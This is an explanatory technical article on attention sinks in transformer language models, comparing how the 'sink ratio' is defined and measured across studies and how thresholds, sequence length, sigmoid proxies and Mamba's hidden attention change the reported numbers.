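# The attention-sink ratio: how attention to the first token is measured and what the number shows

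## Attention weights and the pull of the first token

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the attention in a transformer language model although it carries little information. In most of these models, the sink is the first token of the input, whatever that token is. Researchers summarise the effect in one number, calculated from the model's attention weights. They call it by names such as sink ratio, sink rate and sink mass, and use it to draw conclusions about how a model works or how well its training went.

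### Tokens, layers and heads

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a network for machine translation that relies on attention alone. Jurafsky and Martin call it the standard architecture for large language models in *Speech and Language Processing* (2025). The models discussed here process text from left to right and predict the next token at every position.

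Text enters the model as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. MIT's *Transformers*, a chapter of course notes, gives the example of "talked", which may become "talk" and "ed". Many models put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of the text, and that is then the first token. Otherwise, the first token is the first piece of the text itself.

The model represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, called the token's hidden state. In Llama-2-7B, one of Meta's open models, this vector has 4,096 entries. It passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block that moves information between positions and a feed-forward block that works on each position separately. Each block adds its result to the hidden state, which is therefore a running sum.

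An attention block contains several heads, which run the same computation in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all. Llama-2-7B has 1,024, and Llama-2-70B has 5,120.

### One head, step by step

In each head, three learned matrices turn every token's hidden state into a query, a key and a value. One token's query and another token's key determine how much the first token attends to the second. The second token's value is what it contributes to the first.

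For a query at position i and a key at position j, the head first computes a score. This is the dot product of the two vectors, divided by the square root of their number of entries d:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

The causal mask then sets the score to minus infinity wherever j is greater than i, because a model that is learning to predict the next token must not have access to it. Softmax turns the remaining scores in each row into shares. It exponentiates them and divides by their sum:

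Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ)) for j ≤ i, and Aᵢⱼ = 0 for j > i

Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that token i gives token j. An input of T tokens yields a T × T matrix of weights for each head, with queries as rows and keys as columns. The mask leaves only zeros above the diagonal, so the matrix is lower-triangular, and softmax makes every row sum to 1. The head output at position i is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

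oᵢ = Aᵢ₁v₁ + Aᵢ₂v₂ + … + Aᵢᵢvᵢ

Take the input "The river froze overnight", with one token per word, and a head with invented scores. The query of "overnight" scores 3 against the key of "The", 1 against "froze", and 0 against both "river" and its own key. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7, 1 and 1, which add up to 24.8, so "The" receives 20.1/24.8, or 0.81. If "river" scores 2 against "The" and 0 against itself, and "froze" scores 2, 1 and 0 against the three tokens it can attend to, the whole matrix looks like this:

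| Query | The | river | froze | overnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| river | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| froze | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 |
| overnight | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The first column, "The", receives 3.36 of the four units of attention in the four rows, an average of 0.84 per query. This doesn't require extreme scores, because exponentiation turns a 2-point lead over "froze" into a weight more than seven times as large. Softmax also makes every query distribute a full unit of attention, even a query that matches none of the keys well.

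### What sets the first position apart

The first token is the only one that every query can attend to under the causal mask. The first column of the attention matrix therefore has an entry in every row, and each later column has one fewer entry than the one before. In an input of 4,096 tokens, 4,096 queries can attend to the first token and only one can attend to the last.

The first row has a single entry because the first token can attend only to itself. Its weight on itself is 1 in every head of every layer, so each head's output is the token's own value vector. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the token's hidden state therefore depends only on its own embedding, as if it had passed through a network without attention. Two inputs that begin with the same token have identical first-token states at every layer, even if the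 rest of the text differs.

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested whether this enforced self-attention helps produce the sink. They ran 64-token passages without a BOS token through five models and overwrote the attention weights at position 16 so that this token, too, attended only to itself in every layer. They then measured the share of heads in which position 16 received an average attention weight above 0.3. That share rose from 0.1 to 74 percent in Llama-3.2-3B and from zero to 47 percent in Pythia-1B, but only from 4 to 15 percent in Mistral-7B. The original sink mostly survived. In Llama-3.2-3B, the first token's share fell only from 92 to 88 percent.

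The position signal could also explain the first token's pull. All five models mark position by rotating each token's query and key through an angle that depends on the token's position. When Kiya and colleagues gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position, its pull barely changed; in Llama-2-7B the share of heads went from 93.1 to 92.7 percent. They changed only the key, so position could still have some influence through the query. Still, the two experiments together are good evidence that a token that mixes with no other tokens tends to become a sink, at least in most of these models.

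### How the sink got its name

Researchers noticed heavy attention to the first token years before it was called an attention sink. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) showed attention maps of GPT-2 in which many heads put all their attention on the first token. The paper interpreted this as a null pattern, which appears when the input lacks the linguistic property the head responds to. Vig and Belinkov (2019) measured the effect in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*. In GPT-2 small, over sentences from Wikipedia, an average of 57 percent of attention went to the first token, and in some heads more than 97 percent did. They called this "null attention" and excluded it because they were studying syntax.

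Attention to the first token became a research subject because of an engineering problem. While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text and eventually takes up too much memory in a long conversation. A simple fix is to keep only the most recent tokens, but Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that this fails as soon as the first tokens drop out of the cache.

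They measured the failure in perplexity, a standard gauge of prediction error. A perplexity of 5 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when its cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens. When the cache held the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, the perplexity was 5.40.

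The damage varied greatly between models. The next table gives perplexities from a longer test on 400,000 tokens of books. The total cache size was 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others.

| Model | No initial tokens kept | First token kept | First four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
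| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |

Xiao and colleagues traced the collapse to the denominator of the softmax. In the invented head, removing "The" from the cache leaves scores of 0, 1 and 0 in the last row, and the weights become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The weight on "froze" rises from 0.11 to 0.58. Every remaining value vector now enters the head output at more than five times its usual weight, and later layers receive sums unlike any in training.

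To check whether the result depended on the content of the book's opening words, Xiao and colleagues replaced the four initial tokens with line breaks. Perplexity was 5.60, almost as good as with the real words, so the tokens' position mattered and their content hardly did. They named such tokens attention sinks. Their explanation was that attention with no useful target must still be assigned to some token, and that initial tokens are easily trained to receive it because nearly all later tokens can attend to them.

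*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives a large amount of attention but carries little information. Attention weights show only how much attention the token receives. The evidence that the first token receives a large amount is strong. The survey cites a finding that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98 percent of heads.

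Xiao and colleagues showed the sink mainly through heat maps, which colour each cell of the matrix by its score. Their maps for Llama-2-7B average over 256 sentences of 16 tokens. In the bottom two layers attention stays close to the diagonal, and above them the first column stands out. An appendix adds a plot for inputs of 4,096 tokens, where outside the bottom two layers the last token often gives more than half of its attention to the first.

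Heat maps can show that a pattern exists, but they are much less useful for comparing two models or following one through training, because a full set for Llama-2-7B has 1,024 maps and each can change with the input. Gu and colleagues gave this as their reason for looking for a metric. They averaged each head's first column and compared the result with a threshold.

### Large activations and small values

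Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that sink tokens also have a few extremely large entries in their hidden states. In LLaMA2-7B the largest is about 2,000, against a median of 0.2, and no more than four of the some 40,000 entries in a short input stand out in this way. These massive activations occur at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break, and in the layers after they appear, attention concentrates on the same tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them to one or two early blocks, whose contribution later blocks cancel near the end of the network.

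The value vectors of sink tokens, by contrast, are very small. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, saw this in BERT, an older model that processes text in both directions. Its separator tokens receive large weights but contribute little to the output. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, found the same contrast in LLaMA2-7B-chat, where the value vectors of the two sink tokens have norms close to zero in most heads from layer 3 upwards. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) named the effect "value-state drains".

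A large attention weight can add little to a head's output if the value vector it multiplies is small. Suppose that in the invented head the value vector of "The" is a tenth as long as the others. Its weight of 0.81 then adds less to the output for "overnight" than the weight of 0.11 on "froze". The average of the first column is 0.84 whether the value vector of "The" is the shortest of the four or the longest, so the average doesn't measure how much the first token adds to the output.

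## Two different quantities called the sink ratio

A first-column average such as 0.84 describes a single head. Models have hundreds or thousands of heads, and researchers combine their averages in two ways. Some take the mean over all heads, and others calculate the percentage of heads whose average exceeds a threshold. Papers express both results as percentages and call both the "sink ratio", but the two can differ by tens of percentage points on the same model.

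### One score per head, two ways to combine them

Take an input of T tokens and a model with L layers of H heads each. The first-token score of a head is the average of the first column of its attention matrix:

α₁ = (1/T) · Σᵢ Aᵢ₁, with i running from 1 to T

The score is never zero because the first token's attention weight on itself is always 1. It can range from 1/T (0.016 for an input of 64 tokens) to 1.

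The mean first-token mass, M, is the average of this score over all heads in all layers:

M = (1/LH) · Σ α₁

*Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, January 2026), which proposes an alternative to softmax, uses "sink ratio" for the average attention weight that queries give to the first token. It also reports an "attention density", the average weight that queries give to all other tokens together. In a softmax model the two add up to 100 percent, because each query's attention weights sum to 1.

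The sink-head share, R, is the fraction of heads whose first-token score exceeds a threshold ε:

R = (1/LH) · (number of heads with α₁ > ε)

Gu and colleagues introduced this quantity. They mostly set ε to 0.3, which they found strict and fairly insensitive to input length. They advise comparing models only at a fixed length, such as 64 tokens.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) adopted the share under the name "sink rate". Its formula has the indices swapped, so it averages the first row of the matrix instead of the first column. As printed, the formula would give every head a score of 1/T, because the first token attends only to itself. No head would then pass a threshold of 0.3 on an input of four or more tokens. The paper's high percentages show that this is a misprint.

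*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun and colleagues, March 2026) cites Gu and colleagues for the "sink ratio" but changes the rule. It counts a head if any position in the first half of the input receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average, so a head with its sink on the fifth token counts too. It also divides each column's sum by the input length, T, whereas Gu and colleagues divide it by the number of queries that can attend to the position. This makes the threshold harder to reach for later positions. If every possible query gave all its attention to position 32 of 64, that position would score only 33/64, or 0.52.

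On the same model and input, this version can't be lower than the first-token share, because every head with a first-token sink passes both tests. Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter baseline model has a sink ratio of 46.0 percent, so its first-token share on the same input is at most 46.0 percent.

Older figures also fall into the two groups. The 57 percent that Vig and Belinkov measured in GPT-2 small is a mean first-token mass, while the 92 percent that Kiya and colleagues found in Llama-3.2-3B is a sink-head share. The difference between these two figures is therefore meaningless.

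A third kind of percentage needs no threshold. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports how often the first token receives a query's largest attention weight, counted over every query in every head of GPT2-Medium. On web text, this happened for 76 percent of queries, and the first token received 52 percent of all attention. The 98 percent that Su and colleagues cite for Llama and other models also concerns the largest weight. The largest weight in a row can still be small. In a row of 1,000 tokens, a weight of 0.02 is the largest if every other token receives less.

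### How the mean and the share can disagree

Two hypothetical models have ten heads each. In model A, all ten heads have a first-token score of 0.31. In model B, four heads score 0.95 and six score 0.05.

| | Heads above 0.3 | Sink-head share | Mean first-token mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0.31 |
| Model B | 4 of 10 | 40% | 0.41 |

Model A has a much higher share, but model B has a higher mean. Ranking the two by "sink ratio" could put either one first, depending on the definition.

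The reversal happens because the share counts only whether each head's score exceeds the threshold. If every score in model A rose from 0.31 to 0.90, the share would stay at 100 percent while the mean almost tripled. A drop from 0.31 to 0.29 would reduce the share to zero but hardly move the mean. A sudden jump in the share during training can therefore occur when many heads' scores rise slowly and cross the threshold at about the same time.

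The share does put limits on the mean. Each head above the threshold contributes more than ε and at most 1. Each of the others contributes at least 0 and at most ε. Averaging over all heads gives, for any share above zero:

εR < M ≤ R + ε(1 − R)

With R = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, the mean can be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.86. The minimum score of 1/T narrows this range only slightly, raising the lower limit to 0.243 at 64 tokens.

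At ε = 0.3 the width of this range is 0.3 + 0.4R, so it grows with the share. Gu and colleagues found a share of 99.02 percent in Llama 3 8B, so the mean could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.99. For Mistral-7B, at 97.49 percent, the range is nearly as wide. Once almost every head has passed the threshold, the share is nearly the same whether the heads give the first token a third of their attention or nearly all of it.

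Solving the same inequality for R gives the limits that a known mean puts on the share:

(M − ε)/(1 − ε) ≤ R < M/ε

The limits stop at 0 and 1 because a share can't fall outside that range. For GPT2-Medium, with a mean of 0.52, between 31 and 100 percent of heads could lie above 0.3. Low means give tighter limits. The softmax model that Fu and colleagues trained for comparison has a mean of 0.0546, so at most 18 percent of its heads can exceed 0.3.

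There is also an exact relation. A head with a score of 0.84 counts towards the share at every threshold below 0.84 and at none above it. If one plots the share against the threshold, from 0 to 1, this head therefore adds 0.84 of a head to the area under the curve. The same holds for every other head, so the whole area is the mean:

M = ∫₀¹ R(ε) dε

A single sink-head share is one point on this curve. If two models' curves cross, as those of models A and B do at 0.31, which model has the higher share depends on the threshold. Publishing the share at several thresholds, or the full list of scores, would remove most of the ambiguity with almost no extra work, because researchers already have to compute every head's score to count the sink heads.

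### What the 80 percent for Llama 3.1 405B measures

Barbero and colleagues give two figures for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family. They write in the introduction that almost 80 percent of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the BOS token, and refer to a later section for details. In their list of contributions, they write that 80 percent of the attention heads form strong sinks. The first figure is the mean attention to the BOS token, while the second is the share of heads that count as strong sinks.

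The section with the details gives only the share. Barbero and colleagues ran three models of the family on 170 prompts and counted the heads whose average weight on the BOS token exceeded 0.8. Elsewhere in the paper, they use a threshold of 0.3 unless they state otherwise. The last column of the next table applies the inequality above to their results.

| Model | Heads | Share of heads above 0.8 | Possible mean first-token mass |
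|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 45.97% | 0.37 to 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73.49% | 0.59 to 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78.29% | 0.63 to 0.96 |

In the 405B model, 78 percent of the heads, about 12,600 of them, give the BOS token more than 0.8 of their attention on average. The claim that the token receives 80 percent of all attention may also be true. It would be nearly right if the heads above the threshold averaged 0.90 and the others 0.35. But a mean of 0.65 or 0.95 across all heads would also fit the published count, so the mean would have to be measured separately.

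A reader who assumed the usual threshold of 0.3 would also underestimate the result. At 0.3, a share of 78.29 percent would allow mean attention to the BOS token as low as 0.23. At the actual threshold of 0.8, the mean must be at least 0.63, so most of the attention in this model goes to the BOS token. Lowering the threshold can only add heads, so the 405B model's share at 0.3 must be at least 78.29 percent and could be close to 100.

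Barbero and colleagues conclude from the three models that sinks become stronger as models grow. They expected this because they think that sinks keep information from mixing too much between tokens and that larger models need more of this protection. The counts show that a larger fraction of heads passes 0.8 in the larger models. They don't establish that the mean also rises, because the three ranges in the table overlap. On these figures alone, the 8B model could have a mean of 0.85 and the 405B model a mean of 0.70.

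A second threshold would narrow the ranges. Gu and colleagues found that 99.02 percent of the heads in Llama 3 8B were above 0.3. If the share were the same in its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, where 46 percent of heads lie above 0.8, another 53 percent would lie between 0.3 and 0.8, and the lower limit on the mean would rise from 0.37 to 0.53. This is only an illustration, since the two studies used different versions of the model and different inputs.

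### Proxy scores for sigmoid attention

All of this assumes that the attention weights in each row sum to 1. In models without that constraint, a weight of 0.3 can't be read as 30 percent of the row's attention.

Gu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested whether softmax causes the sink. They trained models with a sigmoid in place of the softmax. The sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores in the row, so a query can give every token a weight near 1 or every token a weight near 0.

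To compute a sink-head share for these models, they divided each weight by the sum of its row:

proxy weight of token j for query i = σ(sᵢⱼ) / (σ(sᵢ₁) + σ(sᵢ₂) + … + σ(sᵢᵢ))

They then averaged the first column and applied the threshold as before. The division that produces these proxy weights is only for the measurement. The model itself multiplies the value vectors by the raw sigmoid weights.

At 1 billion parameters, 45.11 percent of heads in the softmax model were sink heads, compared with 2.46 percent in the sigmoid model. The two models predicted text about equally well, with validation losses of 3.07 for softmax and 3.10 for sigmoid. Gu and colleagues concluded that sinks do not emerge in sigmoid models of this kind up to 1 billion parameters.

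The comparison depends on a proxy weight of 0.3 being equivalent to a softmax weight of 0.3, which is only roughly true. In the last row of the invented head for "The river froze overnight", the scores are 3, 0, 1 and 0, and softmax gives "The" a weight of 0.81. The sigmoid turns the same scores into 0.95, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.50, which gives "The" a proxy weight of 0.35. The exponential function in softmax has no upper limit, but the sigmoid can't exceed 1, so a high score has a much smaller advantage over a moderate one than it does under softmax.

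Unlike the softmax weights, the proxy also changes when the same amount is added to or subtracted from every score. Subtracting 4 from all four scores reduces the sigmoid weights to 0.27, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.02, and their total from 2.68 to 0.35, but raises the proxy weight of "The" from 0.35 to 0.76. By the proxy, the head now has a much stronger sink, even though the weights that the model uses are so small that the head has mostly stopped attending to any token, including the first.

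Both effects matter when a sigmoid model's share is low. For the last query in a 64-token input to give the first token a proxy weight above 0.3, the other 63 weights must sum to less than 2.33, an average of 0.037 each, so the head has to keep almost all of them close to zero. A softmax head reaches the same value when the first token's score is about 3.3 higher than the others, however high or low those scores are.

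Gu and colleagues have a better control in their smaller models, which have about 60 million parameters excluding the embeddings. At that size, they also trained a version that divides the sigmoid weights by the row sum, so the proxy formula gives the model's actual attention.

| Attention in the small models | Sink-head share | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the row sum | 30.24% | 3.74 |
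| Sigmoid, not divided | 0.44% (proxy) | 3.70 |

The last two rows use the same function and measurement formula, so the sigmoid's upper limit can't explain the drop from 30.24 to 0.44 percent. The drop is good evidence that forcing the weights to sum to 1 encourages sinks. The 1-billion-parameter comparison lacks this control because it changes both the function and the normalisation.

A share near zero can still coexist with substantial attention to the first token. With R = 0.0246 and ε = 0.3, the mean proxy score could be as high as 0.32 if nearly all heads were just below the threshold. Gu and colleagues also report that the sigmoid models have no massive activations, which they treat as a second sign that the sink is gone. That evidence is weaker than it once seemed, because Sun and colleagues later trained a model with only small activation spikes and a sink ratio of 42.0 percent.

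Some of the other functions that Gu and colleagues tried can produce negative weights. For these, they used absolute values in both the numerator and denominator of the proxy. A weight of −0.6 then counts as much as one of 0.6, even though a negative weight subtracts the token's value vector from the output instead of adding it.

### Raw weights in a model that discards attention

Fu and colleagues also changed the attention function, but they measured the result without a proxy. Their method, Elastic-Softmax, first computes ordinary softmax weights. It then adds a learned offset τ, divided by the number of tokens the query can attend to, and sets any negative result to zero:

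Aᵢⱼ = max(0, softmax weight + τ/i)

Each head has its own τ, which starts at −1. At that value, a query that spreads its attention evenly over i tokens attends to none of them, because each weight of 1/i is reduced by 1/i.

In the last row of the invented head, the softmax weights are 0.81, 0.04, 0.11 and 0.04. With τ = −1, each loses 0.25, which leaves 0.56, 0, 0 and 0. The raw weight on "The" has fallen by almost a third, so the sink is weaker by Fu and colleagues' measure. But the sink is total when measured with a proxy, because "The" now receives all the remaining attention.

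The same split appears in their trained models. The first two columns of numbers below give their measurements as percentages of one unit of attention per query. The last column divides the first token's part by the sum of those two columns.

| Attention function | On the first token | On other tokens | First token's part of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 5.46 | 94.53 | 5.5% |
| Offset τ, starting at 0 | 1.66 | 15.13 | 9.9% |
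| Offset τ/i, starting at 0 | 4.15 | 37.30 | 10.0% |
| Fixed offset −1/i | 0.54 | 43.16 | 1.2% |
| Offset τ/i, starting at −1 | 0.18 | 40.24 | 0.4% |

In the second and third rows, the raw sink ratio is lower than with softmax, but the first token's share of the remaining attention is almost twice as high, because these variants cut attention to the other tokens even more than attention to the first. The version in the last row, which Fu and colleagues chose for their method, lowers both figures, so their claim to have reduced the sink holds on either measure. The reduction is small in absolute terms because the softmax model already gave the first token so little attention.

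The last column is calculated slightly differently from the proxy score of Gu and colleagues. They divide within each row and then average, so every query counts equally. The last column divides the overall averages, which gives more weight to queries that kept more of their attention. The two results can differ when some queries keep nearly all of their attention and others almost none.

The last row adds up to 40.42 percent, so the method has removed 59.58 percent of the attention. Fu and colleagues report exactly this figure as the method's "attention sparsity". Their measure is therefore the amount by which the total falls short of 100 percent. "Sparsity" usually means the proportion of weights equal to zero, which could be quite different.

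Raw weights and proxies are both valid, but they measure different things. The raw weight is the factor by which the model multiplies the first token's value vector, while the proxy is the first token's share of the query's total attention. A comparison between a softmax model and any other kind needs to report both, or one of them along with the row totals, so that readers can calculate the other.

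### Hidden attention in Mamba

Mamba models have no attention. A Mamba layer processes the text token by token, updating a fixed-size hidden state from which it computes its output. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) nevertheless applied a sink metric to one such model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*.

They relied on a known way of rewriting the layer. Each update is linear in the hidden state, so one can substitute the updates into one another until the hidden state disappears. In each channel, meaning each entry of the token vectors, the output at position i is then a weighted sum of the inputs up to that position:

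yᵢ = Hᵢ₁x₁ + Hᵢ₂x₂ + … + Hᵢᵢxᵢ

The coefficients H form a lower-triangular matrix, like attention weights, and researchers call them hidden attention. The coefficient for token i and an earlier token j is the product of three factors. The first measures how well the two tokens match and can be negative. The second is a positive step size that depends on token j. The third is a decay factor that shrinks with every token between j and i. The coefficients in a row need not be positive or sum to 1.

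Nguyen and colleagues averaged the first column of each matrix and counted the channels, rather than heads, in which the average exceeded 0.3. They sampled 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer and used 170 inputs of 16 tokens each. The share of sink channels rose with depth, and the first token dominated in the last layers. They describe this as the first observation of an attention sink in a state-space model, the family that includes Mamba.

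Their formula for the score contains no normalisation. They mention a softmax only for the maps they display. The choice matters a great deal, as an invented row with coefficients 0.9, −0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 shows:

| Treatment of the row | Value for the first token |
|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | 0.90 |
| Divided by the row sum | 1.13 |
| Absolute values, divided by their sum | 0.56 |
| Softmax of the coefficients | 0.45 |

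All four values exceed 0.3 here, but in other cases some can exceed it when others don't. If all coefficients in this row were a quarter as large, the raw value would be 0.23 and the head would fail the test, but the second and third values would stay the same. In a row where every coefficient is 0.5, the raw value passes the test even though the first token's coefficient is no larger than any other.

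A share that rises with depth could therefore mean that later layers concentrate on the first token, or only that their coefficients are larger. Nguyen and colleagues partly address this by computing the score for every position, and the first token scored highest. Because positions within a layer share the same general scale, this comparison supports the claim that the first token stands out. It doesn't justify reading the threshold of 0.3 as a share of attention, or comparing Falcon-Mamba's percentage with those of Llama or GPT-2. The short inputs also make that comparison harder, since length affects the score.

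Sampling error is a smaller concern. With 200 channels drawn at random, the standard error of a layer's share is at most about 3.5 percentage points, which is too small to explain a steady rise over the whole depth of the model.

The paper's theory also doesn't fully explain a high sink score in Falcon-Mamba. For a simplified version of Mamba, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the vectors of later tokens almost always converge to the direction of the first token's vector or to the opposite direction, and they present the sink as a consequence. But if all the vectors became identical, the match and the step size would be the same for every pair of tokens, and only the decay would still distinguish the coefficients. The decay favours recent tokens, so the first token would receive the smallest coefficient in each row. Later tokens can therefore come to resemble the first one without giving it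 a large weight.

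## How sequence length and the causal mask move the number

Nguyen and colleagues tested Falcon-Mamba on inputs of 16 tokens, Gu and colleagues recommend 64, and Barbero and colleagues measured some of their own models on inputs of 512 to 2,048. All three groups use 0.3 as the threshold for a sink, but it is easier to reach on short inputs. A softmax head that spreads its attention evenly over the available tokens scores 0.21 on 16 tokens, 0.07 on 64, and less than 0.01 on 1,024.

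### The score of a head without a sink

Suppose a head gives every token the same score. Softmax then divides each query's attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to. The first query has only one such token and gives it a weight of 1. The second gives each of two tokens 1/2, and the query at position i gives each token 1/i. The first-token score is the average of these weights:

α₁ under even attention = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) / T

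The sum in brackets is close to ln T + 0.58, so the score is 0.074 at 64 tokens and 0.0073 at 1,024. The score is higher than 1/T because only the last query divides its attention over all T tokens. Every earlier query attends to fewer tokens and gives the first one a larger share. Using 1/T as the baseline would therefore make it too low by a factor of 4.7 at 64 tokens and 7.5 at 1,024.

A head that spreads its attention evenly over the tokens allowed by the causal mask scores 0.31 on a nine-token input, which is above the usual threshold, and 0.29 on a ten-token input, which is below it. On the four tokens of "The river froze overnight" it scores 0.52, so the invented head's 0.84 is less extreme than it looks.

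Inputs that repeat a single token come close to producing even attention in real models. Gu and colleagues proved that in a model without any position signal, all the repeated tokens have the same hidden state and each query attends to them equally. For models that rotate queries and keys, they proved only an upper limit on each attention weight, and this limit shrinks towards zero as the input grows.

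Kiya and colleagues ran repeated tokens through their five models, all of which use rotation. With a threshold of 0.2, between 75 and 96 percent of heads counted as sink heads at 16 tokens, but at most 0.3 percent did at 32. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see scores 0.211 at 16 tokens and 0.127 at 32, so it passes the threshold only at 16. This is enough to explain the high figures, though Kiya and colleagues attribute them to normal fluctuations, which exceed a fixed threshold more easily in short inputs.

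### Later positions and other masks

The score of a later position k averages only over the queries that can attend to it, from k to T:

αₖ = (Aₖₖ + … + A_Tₖ) / (T − k + 1)

For a later token, this average leaves out the earlier queries, which have fewer tokens to attend to, so the baseline falls with position. In a 64-token input, uniform attention gives the first token an average of 0.074, the 16th 0.029 and the last 0.016. A threshold of 0.3 is about four times the baseline for the first token and about ten times that for the 16th.

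Sequence length matters for the experiment in which Kiya and colleagues forced position 16 to attend only to itself, because the intervention sets one of the weights in the average attention to that position to 1. At 32 tokens the average covers 17 queries, so this weight alone can add up to 0.06. At 256 tokens it covers 241 queries, and the weight can add at most 0.004. The share of heads with a sink at position 16 in Llama-2-7B was 89 percent at 32 tokens and still 75 percent at 256, so nearly all of the intervention's effect comes from other queries.

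Some models use a sliding window, in which each query can attend only to the latest w tokens. Only the first w queries can then attend to the first token, so its score can't exceed w/T if the sum is divided by T. Gu and colleagues report that small windows prevent sinks, but at their usual test length of 64 tokens, no head with a window shorter than 20 could score above 0.3 under their formula. With a window of 32, the queries that can attend to the first token would have to give it more than 0.6 of their attention on average for the head to pass 0.3.

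*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) uses a measure without this ceiling. It counts the queries whose weight on a token exceeds a threshold and divides by the number of queries that the mask allows to attend to that token. In small models with windows of 5, 9 and 13 tokens, first-token sinks still tended to appear at the larger window sizes. The trend that Gu and colleagues found is therefore probably real, although their formula may exaggerate it.

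### The first query's fixed contribution

Even in a head with a real preference, the first query adds a weight of 1 that has nothing to do with that preference. If the other queries give the first token m on average, the score is

α₁ = m + (1 − m)/T

With m = 0.29, the score is 0.301 at 64 tokens and 0.291 at 1,024. The head counts as a sink head only at the shorter length, although its other queries give the first token the same attention at both lengths.

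To pass 0.3, the queries after the first need to give the first token an average attention weight of only 0.253 at 16 tokens, compared with 0.289 at 64 and 0.299 at 1,024. The effect is substantial in very short tests and small from 64 tokens on.

This correction and the even-attention baseline don't apply to Mamba, because its coefficients aren't shares of attention. Length still matters in Mamba because of the decay factor. In the short inputs used by Nguyen and colleagues, the first token's influence decays over at most 15 steps.

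### Why the sink-head share falls with length

Length also affects heads that strongly prefer the first token. Suppose the first token's score is always 4 points above the others, which all have equal scores. Its weight is then e⁴, or about 55, times that of any other token. For a general ratio r, the query at position i gives the first token

Aᵢ₁ = r / (r + i − 1)

This weight falls as i grows, because the denominator includes more tokens. The next table shows the resulting scores and the ratio a head needs to reach 0.3.

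| Input length | Score with even attention | Score with r = 55 | Ratio r needed to reach 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.211 | 0.88 | 2 |
| 64 | 0.074 | 0.67 | 9 |
| 256 | 0.024 | 0.37 | 37 |
| 1,024 | 0.007 | 0.16 | 148 |

The same head clearly passes the test at 64 tokens but clearly fails it at 1,024. At 16 tokens, a head passes if it gives the first token only twice the weight it gives each other token.

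Gu and colleagues found this decline in practice. Averaged over 100 sequences, the sink-head share tended to fall as the input grew, and fell more steeply at larger thresholds. They therefore advise comparing models only at a fixed length. They also write that there is no principled way to find the best threshold.

When all scores fall slightly, the share of heads above a threshold falls most if many heads score just above it, which probably explains the steeper decline at larger thresholds. Kiya and colleagues tested 64-token passages without a BOS token and found that 0.3 percent of heads in Llama-2-7B scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while 3.7 percent scored between 0.4 and 0.5. Mistral-7B had the opposite pattern, with 19 percent of heads between 0.2 and 0.3 and less than 1 percent between 0.4 and 0.5. How much a small change in scores affects the share at a given threshold can therefore differ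 between models.

Even when two models are compared at the same sequence length, the length chosen affects how different they look. Kiya and colleagues also tested inputs in which one token is followed by many copies of another. The percentages below give the share of attention heads that count as sinks for the first token at a threshold of 0.3.

| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
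| Llama-2-7B | 89.3% | 77.5% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.9% | 77.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 79.2% | 54.8% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.8% | 15.5% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 62.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

All five models seem to have widespread sinks at 16 tokens, but two of them have almost none at 256, so a very short test can miss large differences between models. These inputs are artificial, and Pythia-1B has a share of 73 percent on ordinary 64-token passages, so the figures don't describe the models' normal behaviour.

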